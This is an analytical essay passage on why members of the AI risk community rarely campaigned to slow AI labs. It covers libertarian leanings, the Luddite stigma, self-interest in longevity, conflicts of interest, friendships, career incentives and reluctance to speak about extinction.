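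The community has too few libertarians for their views alone to explain much of the lack of opposition. Suppose a quarter of the community is libertarian, and only 20% of libertarians favour slowing AI, compared with 60% of everyone else. Even with this very large hypothetical gap, overall support is 50%, only ten percentage points lower than if libertarians agreed with everyone else. If libertarians are a tenth of the community, the difference is four points. In either case, many social democrats could have campaigned against the labs, but hardly any did in 2022.

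Counting self-described libertarians may understate the effect of libertarian ideas, because some of the most widely read writers, including Alexander and Yudkowsky, had libertarian leanings, and their readers may have absorbed a low opinion of government without adopting the label. One commenter on Grace's essay suspected that many people in AI safety were inexperienced with politics, uncomfortable with it, and very negative about what governments can do, a description that could easily fit people who aren't libertarians.

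It is harder to say whether libertarians in the community differ from the others on AI. The libertarian who wrote in favour of regulation had the impression that most of the people he knew in policy and communications were liberal or apolitical, and that they tended to be somewhat more optimistic about AI. The libertarians he knew were more often technical researchers who also did some communications work, and they seemed gloomier. A reader pointed out that selection alone could produce this pattern. People who hate regulation will ask for it only when they are extremely worried, so the libertarians who ask for it will look gloomy even if libertarians in general are not. Their views are therefore weak evidence about the libertarians who kept quiet.

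Libertarian assumptions can also lead people to expect more regulation. One participant in the forum discussion said he shared the rationalists' general bias against government but had never understood why they expected so little regulation of AI. He thought governments regulate frightening new technologies by default, though often thoughtlessly. Someone who expects rules to come anyway has less reason to campaign for them and more reason to work on making them sensible.

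The timing also counts against the libertarian explanation. Another forum participant recalled almost never hearing people in the community demand immediate, strict regulation before 2022, and said such demands then became common. He attributed the change mostly to better AI and more public attention. Few people's politics change that fast. Distrust of government may have made people want more evidence before asking for laws, but it evidently didn't stop them from asking once they had it.

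### The fear of seeming a Luddite

The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Today the word means anyone who opposes technological progress. Grace thought that people who appreciate what technology has done for humanity can find it painful to be even superficially on the Luddites' side. This discomfort would apply to a boycott or a blog post as much as to government regulation.

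She answered that some technologies are better than others, and that a good vision of the future should include the better ones. If AGI is very likely to destroy the world, she argued, it is about the worst technology possible, and leaving it out of a utopia is no more Luddite than leaving out radioactive toothpaste. In a footnote, she guessed that the real Luddites also thought the machines they opposed were the opposite of progress, and asked whether, if so, they had been wrong to resist them.

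A German company sold radioactive toothpaste as a health product in the 1940s. Its customers would have found Grace's comparison baffling, because they thought the radiation was good for them. Similarly, her answer should satisfy anyone who already believes that AGI will probably be a catastrophe, but a researcher who puts the risk at 5% might compare refusing AGI to refusing X-rays.

One reader saw a tension between this answer and another part of the essay, in which Grace argues that people can obstruct a technology without understanding it. Keeping the good technologies and refusing the bad ones requires rules that distinguish them, and a public that simply dislikes "anything in the vicinity" of AI will not produce such rules. Grace could reply that survival is worth losing some medical software. But then the people who feared looking like Luddites would be right that their campaign would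 obstruct useful inventions, even though they did not want it to.

Some of the discomfort was about potential allies. Another commenter predicted that the political will to slow technology would come from "idiots, fundamentalists, people with useless jobs", and seemed to regard this as an argument against slowing it. The argument is poor, since a policy can be sound even if some of its supporters are stupid, but contempt of that kind would keep people away from a coalition like the one Alexander imagined.

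Grace also wrote that understanding minds well enough to make new ones out of mathematics is a deep and fascinating project, and that it can be hard to feel that one shouldn't take part. She answered the Luddite worry and the hope of personal benefit, but she didn't answer this intellectual appeal. Perhaps she didn't need to, because a curious person can spend a career studying how existing models work without making them more powerful. That is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants to be the first to build a new kind of mind.

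### Technology's record as evidence

The LessWrong reviewer who had been hesitant about Grace's draft saw the attachment to technology as sound evidence, whereas the explanations so far make it look like a bias that a careful person should correct for. The review was part of the site's annual look back at the best posts from a year earlier. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed Grace's essay ninth by votes out of 339 nominated posts, and the reviewer agreed that it was among the year's most important.

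The reviewer accepted most of her arguments but wrote that technological progress had been the main cause of humanity's success, which should create "a huge prior against stopping almost any kind of technological development". A prior is the probability one gives a claim before looking at the particular case. On this view, most feared inventions have turned out well, so people should initially doubt any claim that the next one must be stopped, and ask for strong evidence.

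Many of the popular arguments against AI fail this test, in the reviewer's opinion. People complain that AI takes jobs, spoils traditional romance, breaks copyright law and spreads disinformation. Anyone who thinks such harms are enough to stop a technology will end up opposing a huge share of progress. The printing press, for example, put scribes out of work and spread a lot of nonsense. The reviewer was tempted to ally with people who make these complaints, and thought doing so was probably right, but worried that it is hard to keep allies without adopting their beliefs.

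*Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* gives an example of the harm excessive caution can do. The malaria vaccine RTS,S spent 23 years in clinical trials, six of them due to precautions by the World Health Organization after other regulators had approved it. Grace used such delays, including that of the strep A vaccines, to show that slowing technology is possible, while technology's defenders use them to show that slowing it kills people.

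It is less clear how far the record should count against slowing AGI. The record cannot include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it, so it is better evidence about ordinary harms than about extinction. A low prior also doesn't settle whether to slow AGI. Suppose the record suggests that only one invention in a thousand is dangerous enough to stop. If AGI has features that are a hundred times more common among dangerous inventions than among harmless ones, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 9%. That is still unlikely, but most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 9% chance of crashing.

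*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a stronger case for letting AI continue. It disputes a common claim by supporters of a pause, that they can oppose AI and still favour progress because AI is one technology among many. Simple economic models predict that AI able to replace human labour would speed up growth tenfold or more. AI would then account for most innovation, so stopping it would be like stopping technology itself, and pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880.

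This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a pause would do little harm. But a five-year pause would only delay the growth by five years. Someone who feared that electricity had even a small chance of killing everyone could reasonably have asked the Victorians to wait five years, until 1885.

Admirers of technology disagree about whether a pause would end. In Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue*, one participant said that effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, so that even if everyone worked to stop it, they might delay it by a decade or two. The participant said the progress movement, which studies how to speed up scientific and economic advance, sees progress as fragile because most inventive periods in history were short and died out, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going.

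If progress is that fragile, a pause could become permanent. Some of the people Grace talked to feared that AI research, once halted, would never resume and that humanity would never get into space. She also listed the objection that people who never build powerful AI will eventually die when the sun swallows the Earth. She found the fear of a permanent halt so wild that she thought she must be missing some of the reasoning. The history of nuclear power makes it look less wild, since American construction of new reactors nearly stopped for decades after the 1970s, but resuming AI research would be worth far more than resuming reactor construction.

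Some people in technology go further and deny that society can make an exception for AI. They think society in effect has a single dial that sets how much it restricts everything from housing to energy to AI, and that any talk of extinction turns it towards more restriction, even if the speaker wants to restrict only AI. Grace's readers mostly rejected this view, and Alexander's writing is a counterexample, since he has criticised slow drug approval for years while supporting activism for an AI pause.

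Enthusiasm for technology can even be a reason for slowing down, because people who expect more from AI have more reason to worry about its speed. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) predicts an enormous amount of progress in a very short time and warns that it may strain a society that is already fragile. Its author categorically supported a petition for slower progress at the frontier and missed signing it only because of a holiday. He worried most that competition and debt were driving the leading companies.

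### The clean fossil fuel comparison

Jeffrey Heninger, whose studies of abandoned technologies supported Grace's argument about inevitability, thought shared beliefs explained why safety and capabilities people belonged to one community. His short essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (Heninger, 2023), published on 6 May 2023, takes its title from the opening of Alexander's essay. Alexander had attributed the two groups' closeness to history and strategy. Heninger added that both groups think humanity should aim for a technological utopia, and that AGI is the most useful tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align.

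Much of this is far from obvious to outsiders. Heninger broke it into four questions on which reasonable people differ. He answered yes to whether humanity should have long-term goals, a cautious yes to whether those goals should be utopian, "mixed" to whether the obstacles are mostly technical or mostly social, and no to whether AGI is the best way to overcome them.

He then sorted environmentalists by what they think about energy.

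| Environmentalists | Is abundant energy a good aim? | Are fossil fuels the way to get it? | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of degrowth | No | No | People who reject a technological utopia |
| Supporters of alternative energy | Yes | No | People who want progress without AGI |
| Supporters of clean fossil fuels | Yes | Yes, with less pollution | AI safety researchers |

Supporters of clean fossil fuels want scrubbers on coal plants and pipelines that leak less. Heninger would not be surprised if they went to oil companies' parties, or if a pipeline safety specialist founded a fracking company. He was likewise not surprised that AI safety researchers joined or started AI labs. He wanted more people to take the middle position, working for long-term progress while rejecting the idea that AGI is inevitable. For each hope, such as longer life or settling other planets, one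 could ask whether it is better to build AGI and have it work on the problem or to work on the problem directly.

Explanations based on friendship and strategy leave out many safety researchers' attachment to the technology. Unlike Greenpeace, which does not want a better oil company, many safety researchers wanted a better AI lab, and Anthropic's founders set one up. Soares and a colleague even published an essay whose title calls superintelligent AI necessary for an amazing future, "but far from sufficient".

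But Soares also weakens the comparison, because he wants AI development shut down. So does Yudkowsky, whose hopes for the distant future are as grand as anyone's. Someone can believe that AGI is the best route to utopia and still think people should wait fifty years before building it. The shared vision may explain why safety researchers wanted AGI eventually and got on well with the people building it, but it doesn't explain why they didn't ask those people to slow down.

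Safer AGI also differs from cleaner coal in the consequences of failure. When a pipeline engineer fails, there is a spill, and the company repairs the pipe. An engineer who believed that a single leak could end the world would presumably stop building pipelines, whatever they thought about energy. Many safety researchers believed roughly that about a single failure with AGI, so their position is stranger than the one Heninger compares it to.

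There is also no substitute for everything people hope to get from AGI, whereas solar panels can replace coal plants because both produce electricity. Substitutes exist for particular goals, but they may be slower, and their supporters would have to persuade people who expect AGI to achieve all of those goals within a few years.

A LessWrong reader, dr_s, agreed with Heninger and extended the comparison. The reader opposed degrowth because billions of people would die without the energy they now depend on. But the reader argued that if people at the start of the Industrial Revolution had known the danger of relying on fossil fuels, they could have used them briefly and moved on, with slower economic growth but probably less suffering overall. In 2023, dr_s thought AI was still at that early stage.

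### Hoping to live to see it

Grace described the selfish motive with some sympathy. Advanced AI might give people very long lives in which they continually thrive. If it comes a little later, future generations lose almost nothing, but people alive now might die as their ancestors did, on the edge of "a utopian eternity". In Grace's account, this makes it tempting to hope that humanity builds a safe AGI within one's own lifetime.

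*Varieties of Doom* puts this hope at the centre of rationalist culture. It says the age-old quest to defeat death drives LessWrong, which was never really about flying cars or nuclear power plants. The enemy in rationalist stories is time, so their readers might well resent a proposal to slow AI development.

Grace doubted that anyone had to choose between caution and a long life. She thought existing kinds of AI, applied to medicine, might do a lot for longevity, and that progress against ageing might even speed up if developers moved their effort from general agents to narrow medical systems. She added that others disagreed. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is some evidence for her view. It cannot plan or hold a conversation, but two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. However, it has not lengthened anyone's life yet, and DeepMind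 was founded to build AGI.

A self-interested person also has less reason to hurry than it first seems. Suppose AGI built today has a probability *p* of killing everyone and otherwise saves everyone then alive from death. A delay lowers *p* by *d*, but a given person has a probability *m* of dying during the delay. That person's chance of being saved is 1 − *p* without the delay and (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) with it. The delay improves their chance if *d* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*).

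| Person and delay | Rough chance of dying first | Reduction in risk needed if *p* is 10% | Reduction needed if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, one year | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 0.05 points |
| Aged 80, one year | 5% | 4.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Aged 30, thirty years | 8% | 7.8 points | 4.3 points |

A thirty-year-old who cares only about their own survival should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Most respondents to the LessWrong and effective altruist surveys were in their twenties and thirties, so self-interest is a poor reason for them to have rejected short delays. It is a better reason to reject a pause of decades, particularly for those who put the risk at 10%, because the pause would have to remove most of that risk to be worthwhile for them. The case against delay is also stronger for anyone thinking of their parents.

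The same consideration need not be selfish. About 60 million people die every year, and an AGI that cured most diseases would save many of them. In a LessWrong discussion of a paper by Bostrom, one commenter argued that policy should usually favour the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be over speculation about what might happen in millions of years. He thought a pause would gravely harm them by delaying medicine, and he expected a bad reception because saying so "violates a major taboo in the community". In 2022, lc had used a word close to "taboo" about the proposal to slow AI down.

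## Friendship, careers and reputation

lc wanted to slow AI, while the commenter quoted earlier wanted its medical benefits soon, and both thought the community disapproved of people saying such things. Some writers think this social pressure, along with ordinary self-interest, did more to protect the labs than any argument about races or inevitability. Members of the AI risk community lived and worked alongside lab employees, often hoped for jobs at the labs, and did not want officials to think they were cranks.

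### Conflict of interest and motivated reasoning

Someone has a conflict of interest when they are supposed to judge a matter fairly but stand to gain from a particular answer. A football referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict of interest even if he gets every decision right. He is engaging in motivated reasoning if he sees fouls that nobody committed because he wants her team to win. People usually don't notice themselves doing this. A payslip or a marriage certificate is enough to show a conflict of interest, but showing motivated reasoning requires evidence that the person would otherwise have reached a different conclusion.

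Karnofsky acknowledged a conflict of interest in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. His wife, Anthropic's president, had no immediate plan to sell or give away all her shares, and he thought her doing so would make little difference because he could not claim to be impartial about a company she led. He joined Anthropic himself in January 2025. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quotes his wife telling Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and that the term was a bit outdated, which suggests that the labs also worry about their reputations if they are associated with it.

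Readers pressed Carlsmith about money when he announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. One asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company, since he might one day have to conclude that its model was unsafe to train further or release. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He added that shares can sway even someone with sound judgement, because the best decision for the world may still cost that person a fortune. He accepted the shares for the time being, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own freedom and a possible family.

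An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their shares to charity replied that the value of their shares hardly affected them. They could not recall thinking about it while arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. They thought social and professional surroundings distorted people's views far more, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco, for example, easily had ten times the effect. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this and listed things that probably biased them, including having a stable, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings and enjoying being in the know.

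Employees who pledge their shares to charity still have a conflict of interest. According to the same employee, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, so donating $1 million in shares can provide $4 million for good causes. Anyone who cares about those causes therefore has more reason to want the company to prosper.

### Friends, partners and colleagues

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading lab. A founder and several researchers at METR came from the labs whose models it evaluates. METR began at the Alignment Research Center, which was set up by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee. He now heads safety at the US government's centre for AI standards and is married to an adviser at Coefficient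 Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder.

Such ties are unsurprising in a field that hardly anyone else took seriously for about a decade. They also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger who applies to join his team but can message someone he knows. The ties do not rule out criticism, since METR has published unflattering findings about OpenAI.

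But friendship does make some kinds of opposition harder. Alexander's mildest sanction was glaring at a friend who takes a capabilities job, which is awkward only for people with such friends. Elmore, the protest organiser, eventually went much further, announcing in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them. One reader, who had given her organisation $30,000, thought it unwise to write off people like him. Another was inclined to disagree with her but was sure that "social conformity and fear of social risk" was the main reason people did not object more loudly to jobs at the labs. This reader added that most people cannot easily judge whether working from inside makes sense, so they defer to others who broadly approve of it.

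### The Lightcone offices

Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who ran part of this social world, gave the fullest firsthand account of it. They worked at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. In August 2021 Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley for people working on extinction risks, effective altruism and rationality. Rent was $70,000 a month, about one and a half times what Lightcone needed to pay, and food and drink cost another $35,000. An estimated 500 to 600 people used the office, including guests and partygoers. Grace's publisher, AI Impacts, had its main office there.

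Lightcone closed the offices in March 2023. Habryka and Pace (2023) had explained why in messages they then published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka wrote the longest in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and two months before Grace's essay. He thought the community should probably try to delay AI somehow. He expected this to bring it into conflict with a number of AI companies, but wrote that "it's worth the cost". He counted slowing AI among humanity's best chances of survival, and he thought people around him had a really hard time even considering it.

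He partly blamed the surroundings. Many alignment researchers had told him that they thought better away from Berkeley or the core of the community, though he wasn't sure their work showed this. A lot of alignment research looked suspiciously like capabilities research to him. He guessed that people presented the same project as both because this won them credit with effective altruists, who were talented and socially close to many leading capabilities researchers. Even he, who had founded the offices, was anxious about being left out of some important inner circle. He also regretted giving in to pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward.

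Habryka had helped make LessWrong look more respectable, and now feared that this had narrowed what people could discuss there. Several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts and comments, or to threaten their authors with moderation. One of the ideas they objected to was that OpenAI did not seem to take alignment very seriously. None of them had first posted a reply arguing that the author was wrong. He thought people would have discussed most of these ideas openly seven years earlier.

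This is better evidence than most of what people have written about the community's inhibitions, because Habryka received the requests himself. But he did not name the people who made them or say how many there were. They also objected to material about enhancing human intelligence and about using gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population) against malaria, so they seem to have been protecting the community's reputation in general more than OpenAI in particular. Their requests did not keep opposition to the labs off the site, where lc's much more confrontational proposal had been attracting votes since April.

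By January 2023, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX the previous November had given Habryka another reason for doubt. It had exposed a fraud by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Habryka thought Anthropic's plan was to do a lot of capabilities research, have "a seat at the table" when AI became really dangerous, and then be more careful than everybody else. He did not think the plan was bound to fail, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he felt only marginally better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. Without such trust, he wrote, the company was just one more competitor in an arms race. He thought the community had played a substantial role in founding all three leading labs, and would have felt better about a world in which none of them existed, though he was quite uncertain.

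Pace was more concerned about careerism. Many newcomers seemed to him to want an interesting, well-paid job among "nice nerds". Someone he interviewed at the office often couldn't tell whether a new arrival was curious about a piece of research or trying to work out what the community rewarded. Another person had come to look for the next Yudkowsky or Christiano but, when Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities mattered, admitted knowing little about him. Over the previous year Pace had let people in mostly on their standing with effective altruism's organisations and funders, and he no longer trusted that standard.

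A commenter thought the two men had not shown that the offices did any harm. The commenter agreed that effective altruists had been essential to Anthropic but wanted more evidence about DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI's founders may have talked at effective altruist conferences, but they might have started the company anyway. The commenter also didn't see how the offices could have helped to create more labs, since people there generally thought that bringing AGI closer was bad. Finally, the commenter thought that listing possible harms without listing benefits was likely to lead to the wrong answer. Pace had learned of several benefits from interviewing people about the closure.

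Habryka suspected that some of his gloom came from watching a social scene he had liked become more professional. He wrote that people in that position often invent fancy rationalisations for preferring the old ways. If he is right, his criticism of the community may be partly motivated reasoning.

Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts events. When a reader asked how it differed from the offices, one answer was that Lighthaven charges for most things, which makes the people around it less "sycophantic". This suggests that free desks and lunches had encouraged people to please whoever provided them, although the provider in Berkeley was Lightcone, which wanted to slow AI.

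### Desk work, salaries and status

Elmore has offered several explanations for the lack of interest in her protests. She once wrote that on her worst days it seemed effective altruists simply preferred desk work. Such a preference could shape people's views without any greed, since someone who enjoys writing reports and dislikes protesting may sincerely come to believe that more reports are needed. Elmore had worked at Rethink Priorities, where pleasing Open Philanthropy was a huge concern, and she wrote in *You can just leave EA* that this had affected the clarity of her own thinking.

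In June 2025 she made a harsher accusation in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. She said she could see fear in people's eyes when they considered opposing AI companies, and that many of them cared more about belonging to a technological elite than about what happened to the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, agreed with the gist and said he had struggled with courage himself, especially while at OpenAI. He thought the companies had made it cool to race and uncool to say that racing might well kill everyone. He wrote that money, status and peer pressure strongly affect even people who think they are immune.

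Kokotajlo's testimony on this point is stronger evidence than Elmore's because he was describing his own experience. His case also shows that people can resist the pressure, since he refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although he expected to lose his shares for refusing.

Another reader, Denkenberger, guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists opposed a pause because they believed it would increase the danger. He cited Carl Shulman, a researcher who thought a pause would be much more useful later and ranked an early one well below intense work on alignment and government supervision of the labs. Elmore replied that Shulman had told her he was objecting to unilateral pauses. In a poll of forum users that someone quoted under her farewell post, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI and 26% wanted some form of pause immediately. Another 21% would pause after a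 particular event or threshold, 31% preferred other regulation, and only 5% wanted to speed up. Denkenberger was right that an immediate pause lacked a majority, at least among those who answered. But a large minority, 39%, wanted to stop at once, and very few of them can have gone to a protest.

By late 2025 Elmore no longer considered herself an effective altruist. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* she argued that most of the movement's reasons for dismissing a pause came down to its reputation with the industry and access to it. People in the movement had trained to do technical safety research, she wrote, and that work had the highest status. One reader offered a "more mundane" explanation, that people disagreed about how well a campaign would work, how much good they could do inside the labs and how likely doom was.

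Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who uses evolutionary theory, sided with her in the comments. "People respond to incentives," he wrote. "Even EAs." He argued that someone whose chance of a mid-six-figure salary at Anthropic depends on not making a fuss will be tempted to ignore people like Elmore. The salary is realistic, judging by a comment on Carlsmith's announcement that put Anthropic's current offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000.

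But Miller gave no example of Anthropic turning someone away for making a fuss, and Carlsmith is a counterexample. Shortly before starting there, he wrote in a post that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, humanity's extinction or disempowerment. He also wrote that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence yet. He showed the post to the company before publishing it and kept the job. A less well-known applicant might still have decided not to risk such criticism.

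*All of Geoffrey Miller's Comments + Replies* includes his complaint that 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at the labs. Conor Barnes replied for 80,000 Hours that it did not list capabilities jobs at the leading companies and tried to choose jobs that contributed to safety. Another reader thought someone would fill these jobs anyway, so it was better for them to go to someone who cared about the risks. A third applied Miller's reasoning to his own side, arguing that safety organisations also have budgets to protect and that people who expect imminent doom have little reason to present the arguments fairly. Elmore was trying to raise $1 million when she accused others of following the money, but neither her fundraising nor Carlsmith's salary makes them wrong.

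### Shame about sounding extreme

Some people who did not want to work at a lab still avoided saying what they feared. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who replied to Elmore, reported that every policy professional he met in the field was terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, attributed this to shame. He argued that it was self-defeating because listeners notice embarrassment, so a person who treats a belief as shameful teaches others to do the same.

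He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official answered that he had a much bigger worry: superintelligence could wipe everyone out, and this could start in as little as three years.

Soares had also advised friends drafting California's SB 1047 to be far more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were talking about AI rules as a burden on a normal young industry, and he thought this meant they had not heard the warning. A bill requiring annual reports seemed to him an odd response to the possible death of everyone, and he thought people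 notice when something is "fishy". He admitted that he and his friend had each interpreted the same events as support for what they already believed.

His newer evidence came from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he had written with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This surprised the friend who had worked on the bill, but the sample is small. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. It seems politicians can be as embarrassed about this subject as safety researchers are.

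Some readers defended quieter methods. One of them, Buck, agreed that people shouldn't act ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious, because the listener may feel unable to disagree politely. A reader also argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see which opponents it would have won over. Soares recalled that he had expected a more explicit bill to be less likely to pass but to improve the public conversation, which mattered more to him. An adviser who wants to get a modest law passed can therefore have sound tactical reasons to keep quiet about extinction, provided the law is worth having.

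Another reader put the chance of doom at about 25% but did not want to tell officials that AI development was ridiculous and should stop. The reader compared doing so to Iranian leftists confidently saying that the Shah's regime should stop, without knowing what would replace it. Someone replied that many people privately wish AI development would stop but tell outsiders that stopping is naive, because they fear a badly designed halt. The reader admitted to having sometimes done this, and now tries to say more consistently that people obviously shouldn't be building AI. The reader sincerely disagreed with the activists, but the public had still heard less alarm than the reader felt.

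### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Writing as Mass Driver (2025), he estimated in *We're not advertising enough* that at least three people were researching American AI governance for every one advocating policies to decision-makers. He thought this was backwards, because the main obstacle was that companies gain from releasing risky products early, and changing this requires political effort more than further study. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024.

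The estimate supports Elmore's remark about desk work, but the cause may not be fear or snobbery. Green-Lowe himself pointed out that most people who understand catastrophic risk well are computer scientists or philosophers with little experience of politics. Experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages, and hesitate to take jobs that depend on six- or twelve-month grants. These two reasons alone could leave a field with three researchers per advocate. The right ratio is also unclear, and Green-Lowe was asking funders to give more to groups like his.

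Safety researchers gather at the labs because the work is there. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to study the most advanced models, though some employees say they have little more access than academics do. But researchers may find it harder to publish bad news there. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than discussion of its downsides. Another former employee said that the company's review process affected which projects people were willing to start. A researcher who expects the company to block a paper just works on something else, without having to change their mind about AI's risks.

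### Telling motives from disagreement

Comparing lab employees with outside critics reveals little about how a job affects someone's views, because people choose where to work. Suppose 60 of 100 safety researchers favour a pause and 40 oppose one. A lab hires 20 of the opponents and five of the supporters. Now 80% of its safety staff oppose a pause and 73% of the researchers outside favour one, even though nobody has changed their mind. Following the same people over time, or comparing what they say in different circumstances, would be more informative.

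| Comparison | What one would expect if money or friends shape opinions | What one would expect from sincere disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after joining a lab | Views drift towards colleagues' views without new arguments | Views stay the same, or change for reasons the person can explain |
| Before and after leaving | Worries about the lab grow once the job and friends are gone | Worries stay the same, or grow before the person decides to leave |
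| Signed and anonymous answers | Anonymous answers are more critical | Both are about the same |
| People offered lab jobs who accept or decline | Similar views at first, then a growing gap | Any gap exists before the offer |

Each comparison has its problems. People may change their views because of evidence they see inside a company. Someone who leaves in anger may remember more pressure than there was. Anonymous answers can show that people are hiding an opinion, but not whether their surroundings have changed it. Another comparison is between Anthropic employees who sell their shares and those who keep them, since the sellers have less to lose from criticising the company. If the sellers then become more critical and their colleagues do not, money was probably part of why the sellers had held back.

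Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits and wrote that the company might one day have to leave the race unilaterally. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his new colleagues. But he would not rule out learning things that brought his views closer to his colleagues', because he had no strong reason to mistrust his future conclusions.
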